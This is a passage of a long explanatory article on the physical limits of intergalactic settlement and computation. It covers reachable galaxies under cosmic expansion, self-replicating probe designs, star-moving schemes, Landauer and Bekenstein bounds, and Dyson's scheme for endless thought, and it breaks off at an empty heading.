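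The ships would make the delays feel shorter to those aboard, but messages would travel no faster. A trip across the galaxy would still take more than 87,000 years for everyone else, and Reiss and Feng point out that a hostile civilisation could arise in that time. The ships would also be easy to destroy, because hitting even a small object at such speeds would release an enormous amount of energy.

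## How much of the universe can be reached

Cubic growth ends when the expansion of space puts the remaining galaxies out of reach. How far settlers can get before then depends on how fast space expands.

### The farthest that light can go

Cosmologists call the factor by which space has grown since today the scale factor, a. It is 1 now, and once it reaches 2, light, which travels at speed c, will cover only half a light year of comoving distance each year. The comoving distance that light can cover from now on is therefore

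D = ∫ c dt/a.

If dark energy is constant, the scale factor a will eventually double every 12 billion years, and light will cover half as much comoving distance in each doubling period as in the previous one. If this pattern had already begun, light would cover 8.7 billion light years in the first period, 4.3 billion in the second and 2.2 billion in the third. Even over unlimited time, it would cover a total of only 17.3 billion light years.

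The true limit is slightly lower because space is still expanding a little faster than it will later. The expansion rate is H₀√(0.308/a³ + 0.692), where H₀ is today's rate, 1/(14.4 billion years). The number 0.308 is matter's share of the universe's energy, which thins out as space grows, and 0.692 is dark energy's share, which doesn't. Substituting x = 1/a gives, in billions of light years,

D = 14.4 × ∫₀¹ dx/√(0.308x³ + 0.692).

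The function inside the integral stays between 1 and 1.20, so D must lie between 14.4 and 17.3 billion light years. Its value is 16.5 billion light years, the radius of Ord's affectable universe. *Issues on the cosmological constant* gives nearly the same figure, 5.1 billion parsecs or 16.6 billion light years. If the universe contained only matter, the function would be 1/x^1.5 and the integral would be infinite, so light would eventually reach every galaxy.

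Galaxies more than 14.4 billion light years away are already receding faster than light, and some of them are inside the limit. A signal can still reach them because the expansion of space carries it along too.

### Galaxies within reach and the yearly loss

The affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and the observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion. The affectable universe therefore has (16.5/46.4)³, or 4.5%, of the observable universe's volume, so we can reach fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can see.

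Ord starts from an estimate of 0.0009 galaxies in each cube of space a million light years across. Multiplying by the volume gives about 17 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion because nobody knows how many faint ones astronomers have missed. The upper end of his range for the number of stars, 10²¹ to 10²³, is less convincing because it would mean 5 trillion stars per galaxy, when the Milky Way has about 250 billion and most galaxies are smaller. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a study of how fast settlers could spread, uses 10²² stars, which also looks somewhat high.

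The limit moves inward every year. A signal that leaves next year misses the first step of the journey, which is one comoving light year because a is now 1. The volume within reach shrinks by three times that proportion:

3 × 1/(16.5 billion) = 1/(5.5 billion) per year.

That is about three galaxies a year. By the same formula, a delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of the volume, 100 million years 2%, a billion years 17% and ten billion years 83%. Faster ships could make up for a long delay, since the volume within reach grows with the cube of their speed. A 1% increase in speed would offset a delay of about 165 million years.

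### Groups of galaxies that end up alone

Gravity holds groups of galaxies together only over short distances, because its pull weakens with distance while the push of dark energy grows. Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, worked out how far a mass M can keep its hold on an object that is now moving with the expansion. The distance is about

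2.3 million light years × (M/10¹² Suns)^(1/3),

and their simulations agreed with this to within about 10%. The Virgo cluster, with a mass of up to 10¹⁴ Suns, can hold objects out to about 10 million light years. The Milky Way is about 50 million light years from its centre, so the two will separate. Nagamine and Loeb, in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, simulated our own neighbourhood and found that only one massive galaxy will remain within our horizon, formed when the Milky Way merges with Andromeda.

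Ord calculates that the Local Group will be cut off from all other galaxy groups when the universe is about 150 billion years old, some 136 billion years from now. By then the scale factor a will be about 2,750, and a signal will be able to cover only another 6.3 million light years of comoving distance. Ships travelling at 2% of light speed would have to leave before the universe was about 80 billion years old to reach another group.

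Busha and colleagues estimate that the Local Group will become isolated later, when the universe is 175 billion years old. They assume a horizon about 2.5 times as far away as their own figure for dark energy implies, which explains roughly 15 billion years of the difference. Either way, the smallest stars will still be shining, since they burn for trillions of years.

### A probe for every galaxy

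*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes firing probes from the solar system directly at every galaxy within reach, which avoids most of the stops that slow settlement between stars. Each probe would copy itself on arrival, and the copies would build a new launcher and fire probes at the stars of that galaxy. Pausing for a few centuries to do this would add little to a journey of millions of years.

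Armstrong and Sandberg assume people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. A one-gram acorn can build a tree that makes more acorns, so they assume a 30-gram machine could copy itself from asteroid material. Their upper limit for the machine's mass is 500 tonnes, from a detailed design Robert Freitas published in 1980.

The launchers would stay at home, but each probe would have to carry the fuel to slow itself down. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass at launch:

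m₀ = m₁ × exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)],

where m₁ is the mass that arrives, v is the speed to be lost and u is the effective speed of the exhaust. For a fission rocket, u is about 4% of light speed. Stopping from half light speed then multiplies the mass by about a million, so a 30-gram machine needs a probe of over 30 tonnes.

The table lists their three designs. The last column shows how long the launches would take if a Dyson swarm captured a third of the Sun's output and half of that energy went into the probes' motion.

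| Launch speed (% of light speed) | Braking engine | Launch mass | Farthest distance (billion light years) | Galaxies reached | Probes per galaxy | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 80 | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| 99 | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

These counts include only bright galaxies. With Ord's galaxy density, the last count would be about 9 billion. The antimatter row is also based on the extremely optimistic assumption that making the fuel takes no more energy than the fuel contains.

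A coasting probe travels less far than its launch speed would suggest because the expansion of space gradually slows it. Sandberg compares coasting all the way with stopping along the way to build a new launcher. For a probe launched at half the speed of light, stopping every billion years would extend the range from 4.0 to 7.5 billion light years and increase the reachable volume more than sixfold. At 80% of light speed, the volume would grow about fourfold.

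Armstrong and Sandberg propose building the Dyson swarm by taking Mercury apart. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use a tenth of the power to launch material into orbit. They allow five years to turn each batch into mirrors and assume half of the planet is usable. In five years, a square kilometre of collectors could supply the energy to lift material for nearly 700 more square kilometres, so the whole job takes 31 years.

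This calculation counts energy but not the mines and factories, which would have to grow just as fast. If they doubled only every 1.2 years, as in Binder's automated economy, the 55 doublings would take about 66 years instead. The extra time is trivial compared with the journeys that follow. A large error in the energy estimate would also matter little. If the launches needed a thousand times as much energy, they would take about eight months instead of six hours.

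### Fuel, dust and machines that last

Armstrong and Sandberg say the most vulnerable assumptions in the plan for the probes are those about rocket efficiency and dust, because a small change in either has a huge effect.

*Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass*, a forum post, works through the first of these. Halving the exhaust speed of the fission rocket squares the ratio of launch mass to arriving mass, so each probe needs about a million times as much fuel. According to the post, the programmer Oliver Habryka found a design using known materials, the fission-fragment rocket, that might reach exhaust speeds of 3–5% of light speed, though nobody has built one. The launch mass for a 30-gram machine would be about 2,700 tonnes at 3% and under 2 tonnes at 5%.

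Fuel can also be a problem for heavier machines, even when launch times are short. With 500-tonne machines, the fission launches would take 938 years, which is very short by cosmic standards, but the probes would need about 40,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains. At the other extreme, a 30-gram machine would need a rocket engine that still worked when the engine and fuel together weighed only a few grams.

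They reply that other ways of braking could replace the rocket. A probe might slow itself against a galaxy's magnetic field, and one aimed at a very distant galaxy would lose most of its speed to the expansion of space. These methods would eliminate the need for most of the fuel, but nobody has tested them near these speeds.

Dust is dangerous because of the speed of impact. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, which they take as the most a probe could survive. If a probe with front area A travels a distance d through space with ρ dangerous grains per unit volume, one survivor requires about

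exp(dAρ)

launches. They calculate 31 for the farthest galaxies and round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the number would be nearly 10¹⁵. They conclude that even leaving the Local Group would then become difficult, but their formula is less pessimistic. A probe could still travel some 400 million light years, on average, before a fatal collision. That is far enough to cross between clusters of galaxies and launch again.

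The formula also assumes a front of one square centimetre. A 35-tonne uranium probe that narrow would be about 18 kilometres long. A wider one would hit more grains, but Sandberg points out that heavier probes can also absorb harder impacts. At half light speed, a grain would need a mass of around a tenth of a gram to break a probe of this mass apart completely. Smaller grains could still destroy vital parts, so the probe would need shielding.

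Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, questions whether probes could copy themselves at all. On Earth, refiners use gravity, water and air to separate useful elements from rock, and furnaces need heat-resistant linings that must themselves be made in furnaces. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a self-copying factory could make 90–96% of its own parts. Marinko replies that the remaining parts, such as computer chips, precision bearings and wire insulation, are the hardest to make.

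Readers answered that some asteroids contain metallic iron and others contain carbon compounds, and that a spinning factory would have artificial gravity. They also pointed out that living things copy themselves without a factory. Life shows that small self-copying systems are possible, but an acorn grows in soil and air and doesn't have to build a rocket. Marinko accepts that physics allows the machines but asks for a worked-out process from raw rock to finished parts, which none of these replies provides.

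Marinko also doubts that the probes would withstand ageing. Engineers have little experience of machines running for more than about 50 years, and these probes would have to last for millions or billions of years. Even the trip to Andromeda would take 3.7 million years at 71% of light speed, according to *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022), and the braking fuel would have to stay usable for 2.6 million years, as measured on board.

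Armstrong and Sandberg's fuels would decay during a long flight. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a probe that flew at half light speed for two billion years would arrive with about a sixth of its supply left. Their fusion rocket burns tritium, which has a half-life of 12 years. The probes would have to carry equipment to make fresh fuel, such as tritium from lithium, shortly before braking.

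None of these problems rules out travel between galaxies. But together they make it uncertain whether settlers could reach billions of galaxies or only those in nearby clusters, even though launching takes little energy.

### Bringing the stars home

Settling distant galaxies leaves their resources scattered among groups that will lose contact. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, considers bringing stars back to the Local Group before the expansion carries them away. Settlers would build a Dyson swarm around each star and use its light to push it home. If a fraction η of the energy goes into the star's motion, its speed after a time t is

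v = √(2ηLt/M),

where L is the star's power output and M its mass. With η = 1, a star like the Sun would reach 1.2% of light speed after a billion years.

The best stars to collect have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. Heavier stars usually burn out on the way, and lighter ones are often too dim to outrun the expansion. Hooper estimates that if ships and stars can travel at up to 10% of light speed, settlers could collect stars in this range out to about 160 million light years, and a few from as far as 210 million. The Local Group would then have several thousand times as much starlight 30 billion years from now as it would otherwise. With a limit of 1% of light speed, the distance falls to about 65 million light years.

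This assumes that nearly all the light goes into moving the star. Reflecting the light in one direction would give a star like the Sun only 0.007% of light speed after a billion years, about 170 times less. Hooper suggests throwing out part of the star, or of another star, as propellant, but does not specify how. Because momentum is conserved, the star can receive half of the energy only if the propellant weighs at least as much as what remains of the star, and 90% only if it weighs nine times as much. Accepting half would lower the speed by only 30%, so the plan could work with less than perfect efficiency, but it would use up a lot of stellar material.

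Loeb (2018), in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, objects that nobody knows how to move a star, and that stars like the Sun shine for only about ten billion years. The second objection applies mainly to the heavier stars in Hooper's range, because a star with 0.2 times the Sun's mass lasts about 560 billion years by Hooper's formula.

Loeb suggests moving the civilisation to a galaxy cluster instead of moving stars to the civilisation. Gravity has already gathered the equivalent of about a thousand Milky Ways into each large cluster. Virgo is the nearest, and the Coma cluster is six times as far away. Ships would need to exceed 1% of light speed to cover 100 million light years within a period equal to the universe's present age. A cluster would provide resources on a scale similar to Hooper's plan.

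Both plans give up most of what settlers could reach. A sphere 160 million light years in radius holds only about a millionth of the volume of the affectable universe. Ord calculates that even a civilisation that could carry matter at light speed could bring back the content of at most about 2 billion galaxies to one place. Its settlers could go only half as far because they would have to return before cosmic expansion cut them off.

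### From cubic growth to a plateau

The table shows the volume reached over time by a sphere that expands from now at light speed. It compares that volume with the final total and with the volume that cubic growth would give if space stopped expanding today.

| Billion years from now | Share of final volume reached | Cubic growth without expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 9% | 22% |
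| 30 | 56% | 6 times the final volume |
| 60 | 91% | 48 times |
| 100 | 99% | 220 times |

Growth is almost perfectly cubic for the first billion years, falls clearly below the cubic rate within ten billion, and nearly stops after a hundred billion. Settlers who travel at a constant lower speed follow the same curve to a lower plateau, which is an eighth as high at half light speed and a thousandth as high at a tenth of light speed. Other civilisations could lower the plateau further by settling some of the galaxies first.

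The amount of matter that settlers can reach plateaus, but the power they can draw from it can still change. About 98% of the matter is dark matter or thin gas between galaxies, which Ord notes may never be usable. Starlight will fade over trillions of years, but it carries away only a tiny part of the stars' mass. Dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of its mass as light, so settlers who learned to do that would still have most of their energy supply left when the last stars went out.

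## The view that the total amount of computation is finite

Settlers who hold every galaxy they can reach have a fixed stock of matter and can probably get only a finite amount of computation from it. Energy limits how many operations a machine can perform per second. Energy and size together limit how many bits it can store. The second law of thermodynamics limits how many bits it can ever erase. This last limit is the one that matters for the total, because a machine with limited speed and memory could still run indefinitely if running used up no energy.

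### Speed and storage

A computer has performed an operation only if its new state can be reliably told apart from the old one. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least a time

t = h/4E

to make such a change, where h is Planck's constant. Earlier results had used the spread in a system's energy instead of the average. Since the spread can be as large as you like for a given average, they set no limit on a machine with a fixed amount of energy.

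One joule therefore allows 6 × 10³³ changes a second if the system flips back and forth between two states, or half as many if it passes through a long sequence of different states. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that can reach the limit exactly. A system with some chance of being in each of its possible states cannot reach it, so thermal noise would keep real machines at least slightly below the limit.

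In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied the theorem to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. By E = mc², it has 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second at the two-state rate. Dividing the energy among more processors would make each one slower and leave the total rate unchanged.

The limit on storage comes from black holes. When an object falls into one, its entropy disappears from view. The hole's own entropy, which is proportional to its surface area, has to rise by at least as much, or total entropy would fall. But an object of radius R and energy E can add only so much area. As Bekenstein, in *Black holes and information theory*, explains, the object can therefore hold at most

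I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π. The bound applies to objects whose own gravity is weak. Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, examined several supposed counterexamples, including objects with many kinds of nearly massless particle, and found a reason in each case why the bound still holds.

The formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for Lloyd's laptop. Lloyd's figure is only 2.1 × 10³¹ because he calculated the entropy of a litre of pure radiation with the laptop's energy, which would be at nearly 600 million kelvin. Bekenstein mentions a tighter bound for systems whose entropy grows in proportion to their size. That bound gives roughly 10³¹ bits for the laptop, so Lloyd's estimate is probably close to the real maximum at that density.

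Lloyd also considered two other forms that the kilogram could take.

| Form of the kilogram | Bits stored | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation filling one litre | 2 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Black hole | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Ordinary matter with one bit per nucleus | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ |

The black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and nobody knows whether its radiation would carry a readable answer. The computer made of ordinary matter is the most plausible of the three, because experimenters already store single bits on individual atoms.

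None of these figures limits the total number of operations, because a machine can in principle recover the energy it uses for each step and use it again. A machine with N bits of memory can go through up to 2ᴺ states before it must repeat one. For Lloyd's laptop, that is 2 to the power of about 10³¹ states, and negentropy would run out long before the laptop had gone through them all.

### Computing without erasing

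Landauer's limit applies to erasure, and ordinary logic erases information all the time. An AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. If it returns 0, the output doesn't show which of the three other possible inputs occurred.

Reversible computing uses gates that keep this information. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. Circuits made of such gates can run any program.

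A computer that erases nothing fills its memory with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett found that it can clear them without erasing anything by running the program, copying the answer into blank memory, and then running the program backwards. Suppose a program takes 10¹⁵ steps to produce a 1,000-bit answer. Ordinary gates might erase around 10¹⁵ bits along the way. Bennett's method uses up only 1,000 bits of blank memory, though it needs about twice as many steps and much more working space.

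Blank memory also runs out, so a machine that keeps saving new answers must eventually erase old ones. It could undo an old answer by rerunning the program that produced it, but not if the answer depended on observations the machine no longer has.

Errors are harder to avoid. When heat flips a bit at random, the machine has no record of how to reverse the change. Error correction can find the bad bit by comparing it with redundant copies, but this leaves a record of which bit was wrong. That record is also random, and erasing it takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit.

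This would be a severe problem for Lloyd's laptop, which can get rid of errors only by radiating them from its surface. At its temperature it could remove about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits a second, so it could tolerate errors in at most about one operation in ten billion. Removing errors at that rate would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, as much as the Sun, and would use up the laptop's entire rest energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that such a computer would have to run well below the maximum speed.

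### Noise and the cost of speed

Better design can't remove the need to erase, at least for machines that update all their memory at every step. In *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* (1996), Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues proved that if a reversible circuit receives all its bits at the start and has noise on every wire, it must grow exponentially in size with the number of steps to be useful. One design starts with many copies of each input bit and takes a majority vote among groups of three after every step. It needs 3ᵈ copies of each bit to run for d steps, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100 steps.

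*Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) proves a similar result for grids of cells that all update at once. Noise wipes out an input of n bits in a number of steps proportional to log n, before any one cell can receive information from the whole input. A machine that works on a small part of its memory at a time and protects the rest from noise might do better, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

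How long a computation can last also depends on the type of noise. *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs* (2026) describes earlier work by Ben-Or, Gottesman and Hassidim on quantum computers that receive no fresh bits. If noise scrambles the quantum bits completely, computation lasts only for a time that grows logarithmically with the machine's size. If noise makes idle bits decay to their lowest energy state, computation can last exponentially long, because the decayed bits serve as new blank memory. This is consistent with the second law because the surroundings absorb the entropy.

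A reversible computer also has to be pushed forwards, which creates entropy. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, note that this cost per step is inversely proportional to the time each step takes. Running slowly makes it smaller, but gives errors more time to occur. If errors happen at a constant rate, the entropy cost per step is

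a/t + bt,

where t is the time per step and a and b are constants that depend on the hardware. The cost is lowest when t = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab). Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 10⁻¹² bit-seconds and b is 10⁻⁴ bits per second. The best speed is then 10,000 steps a second, and each bit of negentropy pays for 50 million steps.

Reversible computing could therefore greatly increase the total amount of computation, but the total stays finite as long as the energy used per step cannot fall towards zero. Dyson's proposal for endless thought depends on the energy per step falling towards zero.

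### How close present hardware is

Today's chips are far from Landauer's limit. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) uses a figure of 0.65 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules for each switch of a gate in a high-performance chip. That is about 230,000 times the minimum at room temperature, or 5.4 orders of magnitude. Including the energy lost in power stations and transmission lines widens the gap to 5.7 orders of magnitude.

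Whole computers are less efficient than single gates because they also use energy for memory and communication. The supercomputer El Capitan uses about 400 times as much energy per bit of its results as a single gate uses to switch, or about 90 million times the minimum.

The energy per switch has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, so engineers have closed more than two-thirds of the original gap to the limit on a logarithmic scale. Since 2000, the number of computations per joule has doubled about every 2.6 years, and at that pace gates would reach the limit in about 46 years. But the industry's roadmap projects that the energy per switch will only halve between 2023 and 2033. At that rate, reaching the limit would take about 180 years.

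Cooling the chip doesn't help by itself. Experimental superconducting circuits at 4.2 kelvin use as little as 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per switching element, about half of Landauer's limit at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to pump their heat into a warm room, and the total including the refrigerator's energy is 30 to 30,000 times that limit.

### What one Sun could pay for

By Landauer's limit, an amount of energy E can erase at most E/(kT ln 2) bits, where T is the temperature at which the heat is released. The Sun's mass has a rest energy of about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules. At today's sky temperature of 2.725 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 2.61 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the Sun's rest energy could erase at most about 7 × 10⁶⁹ bits. That would support about 3 × 10⁴⁵ human lives of 80 years, using Binder's rough figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain and assuming each operation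 erases one bit.

The sky will get much colder. The temperature of the background radiation falls in proportion as space expands, but if dark energy is constant it can't fall to zero. An observer in an accelerating universe is surrounded by a horizon, the distance beyond which no signal can ever arrive. In theory this horizon gives off extremely faint radiation, as a black hole does, at the de Sitter temperature

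T = ħH/2πk,

where H is the expansion rate. Gurses gives this temperature as 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, while Bennett and colleagues give 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰. The higher figure matches today's expansion rate, which will fall to √0.692, or 83%, of its present value as matter thins out. That gives the lower figure, which is the better one for the far future. The background radiation will cool to that level after space has doubled in size about 100 times, which will take around 1.2 trillion years.

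At 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, the Sun's rest energy could power about 8 × 10⁹⁹ erasures. These figures assume that a civilisation can turn all of a star's mass into usable energy. The table also shows two less demanding methods.

| How the Sun's mass becomes energy | Erasures at 300 K | Erasures at today's sky temperature | Erasures at the de Sitter temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete conversion | 6 × 10⁶⁷ | 7 × 10⁶⁹ | 8 × 10⁹⁹ |
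| Dropping it into a non-rotating black hole (5.7%) | 4 × 10⁶⁶ | 4 × 10⁶⁸ | 5 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Fusing hydrogen into helium (0.7%) | 4 × 10⁶⁵ | 5 × 10⁶⁷ | 6 × 10⁹⁷ |

The choice of engine changes the total amount of computation by a factor of about 140 at most, while the final drop in temperature changes it by a factor of 10³⁰. Bennett and colleagues dispute that a civilisation would gain the factor of 10³⁰ by waiting.

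A machine can't quite reach either of the lower temperatures, because heat flows into the sky only from something warmer. The closer the machine's temperature is to the sky's, the larger its radiator has to be. Gurses calculates that getting rid of 10²⁶ watts, a quarter of the Sun's output, at 3 kelvin would take a sphere with a radius of 2.3 × 10¹⁵ metres, about 15,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Near the de Sitter temperature, a civilisation could release heat only extremely slowly, so it would need an immense amount of time to use up its budget.

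### The energy that one civilisation could gather

Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, extended this kind of budget to everything a civilisation could collect in one place. They imagine sending self-copying machines in all directions at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn the matter they find into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and beam the energy home.

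Like Ord's settlers who have to return home, the civilisation can use only matter within half the distance to the horizon, which is an eighth of the volume. The expansion of space also stretches the radiation on its way home, which reduces its energy. Krauss and Starkman estimate that one-eighth of the energy survives on average, so the civilisation receives 1/64 of the rest energy of the matter within the horizon. That is 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, or the rest energy of about 2 × 10²⁰ Suns.

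Their formula gives too low a figure because it lowers the density of distant matter to allow for expansion but keeps the volume at its present size, which leaves out some of the matter. With all the matter included, about 1/22 of the energy would get home, roughly three times what the formula gives. They also assume that space already expands as it will when only dark energy is left, and estimate that correcting for this would double the energy. But their total includes dark matter, which a civilisation may never be able to use. Ordinary matter alone would provide about a sixth as much.

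Dividing 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules by the energy needed to erase one bit at the de Sitter temperature gives their limit, 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. They use the present expansion rate and therefore the higher temperature. They infer that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't continue for more than 600 years anywhere in the universe. This agrees with a simple count, since going from a single bit to 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ takes about 399 doublings, or about 600 years at 18 months each.

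But computing won't start from a single bit. Gurses estimates that the data centres of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a second if they all ran as efficiently as El Capitan. If that rate doubled every 18 months and each operation erased a bit, the total would reach the limit in about 440 years. Moore's law would almost certainly fail before then. Once gates reached Landauer's limit, irreversible computing could double only if the power supply doubled or the heat went somewhere colder. The speed of light prevents a power supply from doubling every 18 months for long.

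Krauss and Starkman also consider leaving the matter where it is, computing there and sending back only the results. This avoids the energy lost when beams carrying it home are stretched, but distant computers have limited time before they lose contact with home. A computer a quarter of the way to the horizon would have about 15 billion years. They estimate that this method would process about a sixth as many bits as gathering the energy first.

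Both methods require everything to end up in one place. Settlers who didn't need to report home could go on computing after they lost contact, though no single observer would ever learn all the results. The matter in the affectable universe, including dark matter, has a rest energy of about 4 × 10⁶⁹ joules. If isolated groups of galaxies could use all of it at the de Sitter temperature, they could together perform about 2 × 10¹²² erasures, more than 100 times Krauss and Starkman's limit.

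### Room for entropy

Gurses derives a higher limit that doesn't depend on how much energy anyone could collect. Erasing a bit produces at least k ln 2 of entropy, so if a causally connected region can hold only a finite amount of entropy, it also allows only a finite number of erasures. By this reasoning, the region inside our horizon allows about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations in total.

The horizon's area sets the maximum number of operations. Like a black hole, the horizon has an entropy proportional to its area, which in empty space with constant dark energy would be about 3 × 10¹²² k. Dividing this entropy by k ln 2 gives the maximum. By comparison, *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) puts the entropy of everything in the observable universe at about 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ k, most of it in supermassive black holes.

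Gurses relies on three main assumptions. The density of dark energy must stay constant. The second law must apply to horizons as well as ordinary matter, which physicists have proved only for simplified cases. And no observer's region can ever contain more entropy than it would if it were empty, a limit that the physicist Raphael Bousso proposed in *Positive vacuum energy and the N-bound* (2000). If dark energy faded to nothing, Bousso's limit would become infinite. If its density grew instead, the horizon would shrink. Krauss and Starkman calculate that the de Sitter temperature would then rise, so it would be better to compute early.

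The cap covers every way of erasing bits, including those that use cold or highly ordered matter instead of energy. It doesn't apply to reversible steps, which the region could perform at up to 2.3 × 10¹⁰³ a second. This rate is the Margolus–Levitin limit for the largest ordinary black hole that could fit inside the horizon.

Gurses's cap is about 350 times Krauss and Starkman's limit because the cap measures how much entropy can be added, whereas their limit measures how much energy a civilisation could collect. Adding that much entropy as heat at the de Sitter temperature would take about 10⁷⁰ joules, nearly 300 times what they think any civilisation could collect. Even all the matter in the affectable universe has less than half the energy required.

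Three differences account for the gap. Krauss and Starkman's estimate is lower by a factor of 64 because distant energy is out of reach or weakens on the way back. It is lower by another factor of about 3.5 because only matter can serve as fuel, while most of the energy within the horizon is dark energy. Using the present expansion rate instead of the lower future one reduces it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of about 340, which matches the gap apart from rounding.

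The cap is also too high for another reason, which is that the horizon already holds most of the entropy it ever will. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) estimates the horizon's present entropy at 2.9 × 10¹²² k. The horizon is 16.5 billion light years away and will settle at 17.3 billion, so its area will grow by only about 10%. That leaves room for about 4 × 10¹²¹ erasures. This estimate is rough, since a civilisation that moved enough matter would change the horizon's size.

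## Whether thinking could go on forever

A finite stock of energy could support endless thought if each thought used half as much energy as the one before, because the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never adds up to more than 2. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, argued that living things could ration their energy in a similar way in a universe that expands and cools forever. Nearly two decades later, astronomers discovered that the expansion is speeding up. If dark energy is constant, empty space never cools below the de Sitter temperature, so the energy needed for a thought can't keep falling and the scheme fails. Recent surveys have found some evidence that dark energy is not constant.

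### Slower thoughts in a colder universe

Dyson assumes that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material. If it needed flesh and blood, life would have to stay warm and would die out when its fuel ran out. Otherwise, life could move into other materials as the universe cooled. Dyson proposes that if someone copied a creature exactly, but with every energy a hundred times smaller, and put the copy somewhere a hundred times colder, it would have the same experiences a hundred times more slowly. This fits quantum mechanics, in which systems with lower energies change more slowly, but nobody has tested it on anything alive.

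A creature's subjective time is then the number of moments it experiences,

u = f∫θ dt,

where θ is its temperature and f is 1/300 per kelvin per second. This value gives a person at 300 kelvin one moment of consciousness per second. A copy at 3 kelvin would have one every 100 seconds.

Each moment also creates an amount of entropy, Q, which Dyson calls the creature's complexity. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, so Q is about 10²³ bits. The heat produced per moment is kQθ and the number of moments per second is fθ, so the power needed is

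m = kfQθ².

The copy at 3 kelvin would need only 0.02 watts.

Suppose the temperature falls as t⁻ᵖ, where t is the age of the universe. Subjective time grows without limit if p is at most 1, and the total energy used is finite if p is more than ½. Any p above ½ and up to 1 seems to give endless experience from a finite amount of energy.

But the creature also has to get rid of its waste heat. Dyson calculates that N electrons can radiate at most an amount proportional to Nθ³. Halving the temperature therefore divides the heat produced by four but the heat that can escape by eight. The creature can't cool itself below

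θ = (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² kelvin.

For humanity as a whole, Dyson takes Q to be 10³³ bits and N to be 10⁴², the number of electrons in everything alive on Earth, which gives a minimum temperature of 10⁻²¹ kelvin. Using more electrons would lower it, but the supply of matter is finite, and a creature can't become simpler forever and still think. A creature that can't cool any further needs constant power, so it eventually uses up any finite store of energy.

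Dyson's way round this is hibernation. The creature thinks for only a fraction g of the time, while its radiator keeps working as it sleeps. Its average heat output falls by the factor g, and so does the minimum temperature. The formulas become

u = f∫gθ dt and m = kfQgθ².

If the fraction of time awake, g, and the temperature, θ, both fall as t⁻ᵖ, subjective time is the integral of t⁻²ᵖ, which is infinite if p is at most ½. The energy used is the integral of t⁻³ᵖ, which is finite if p is more than ⅓. Dyson chooses p = 3/8, so subjective time grows as the fourth root of t. When the universe is 10,000 times its present age, a society on this schedule would live at about 9.5 kelvin, be awake 3% of the time, and have experienced about 500 billion years since today. To experience ten times as much, it would have to wait until the universe was about 7,000 times older than that.

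Dyson estimates that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need 6 × 10³⁰ joules for all future time, which he compares to eight hours of the Sun's output. His formula gives about 1.4 × 10³¹ joules, or ten hours of solar output, if the present age of the universe is taken as 13.8 billion years. A galaxy could support a society 10²⁴ times more complex. He also calculates that two distant societies could exchange an unlimited number of messages using a finite amount of energy by moving to lower and lower radio frequencies.

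### Objections from Krauss and Starkman

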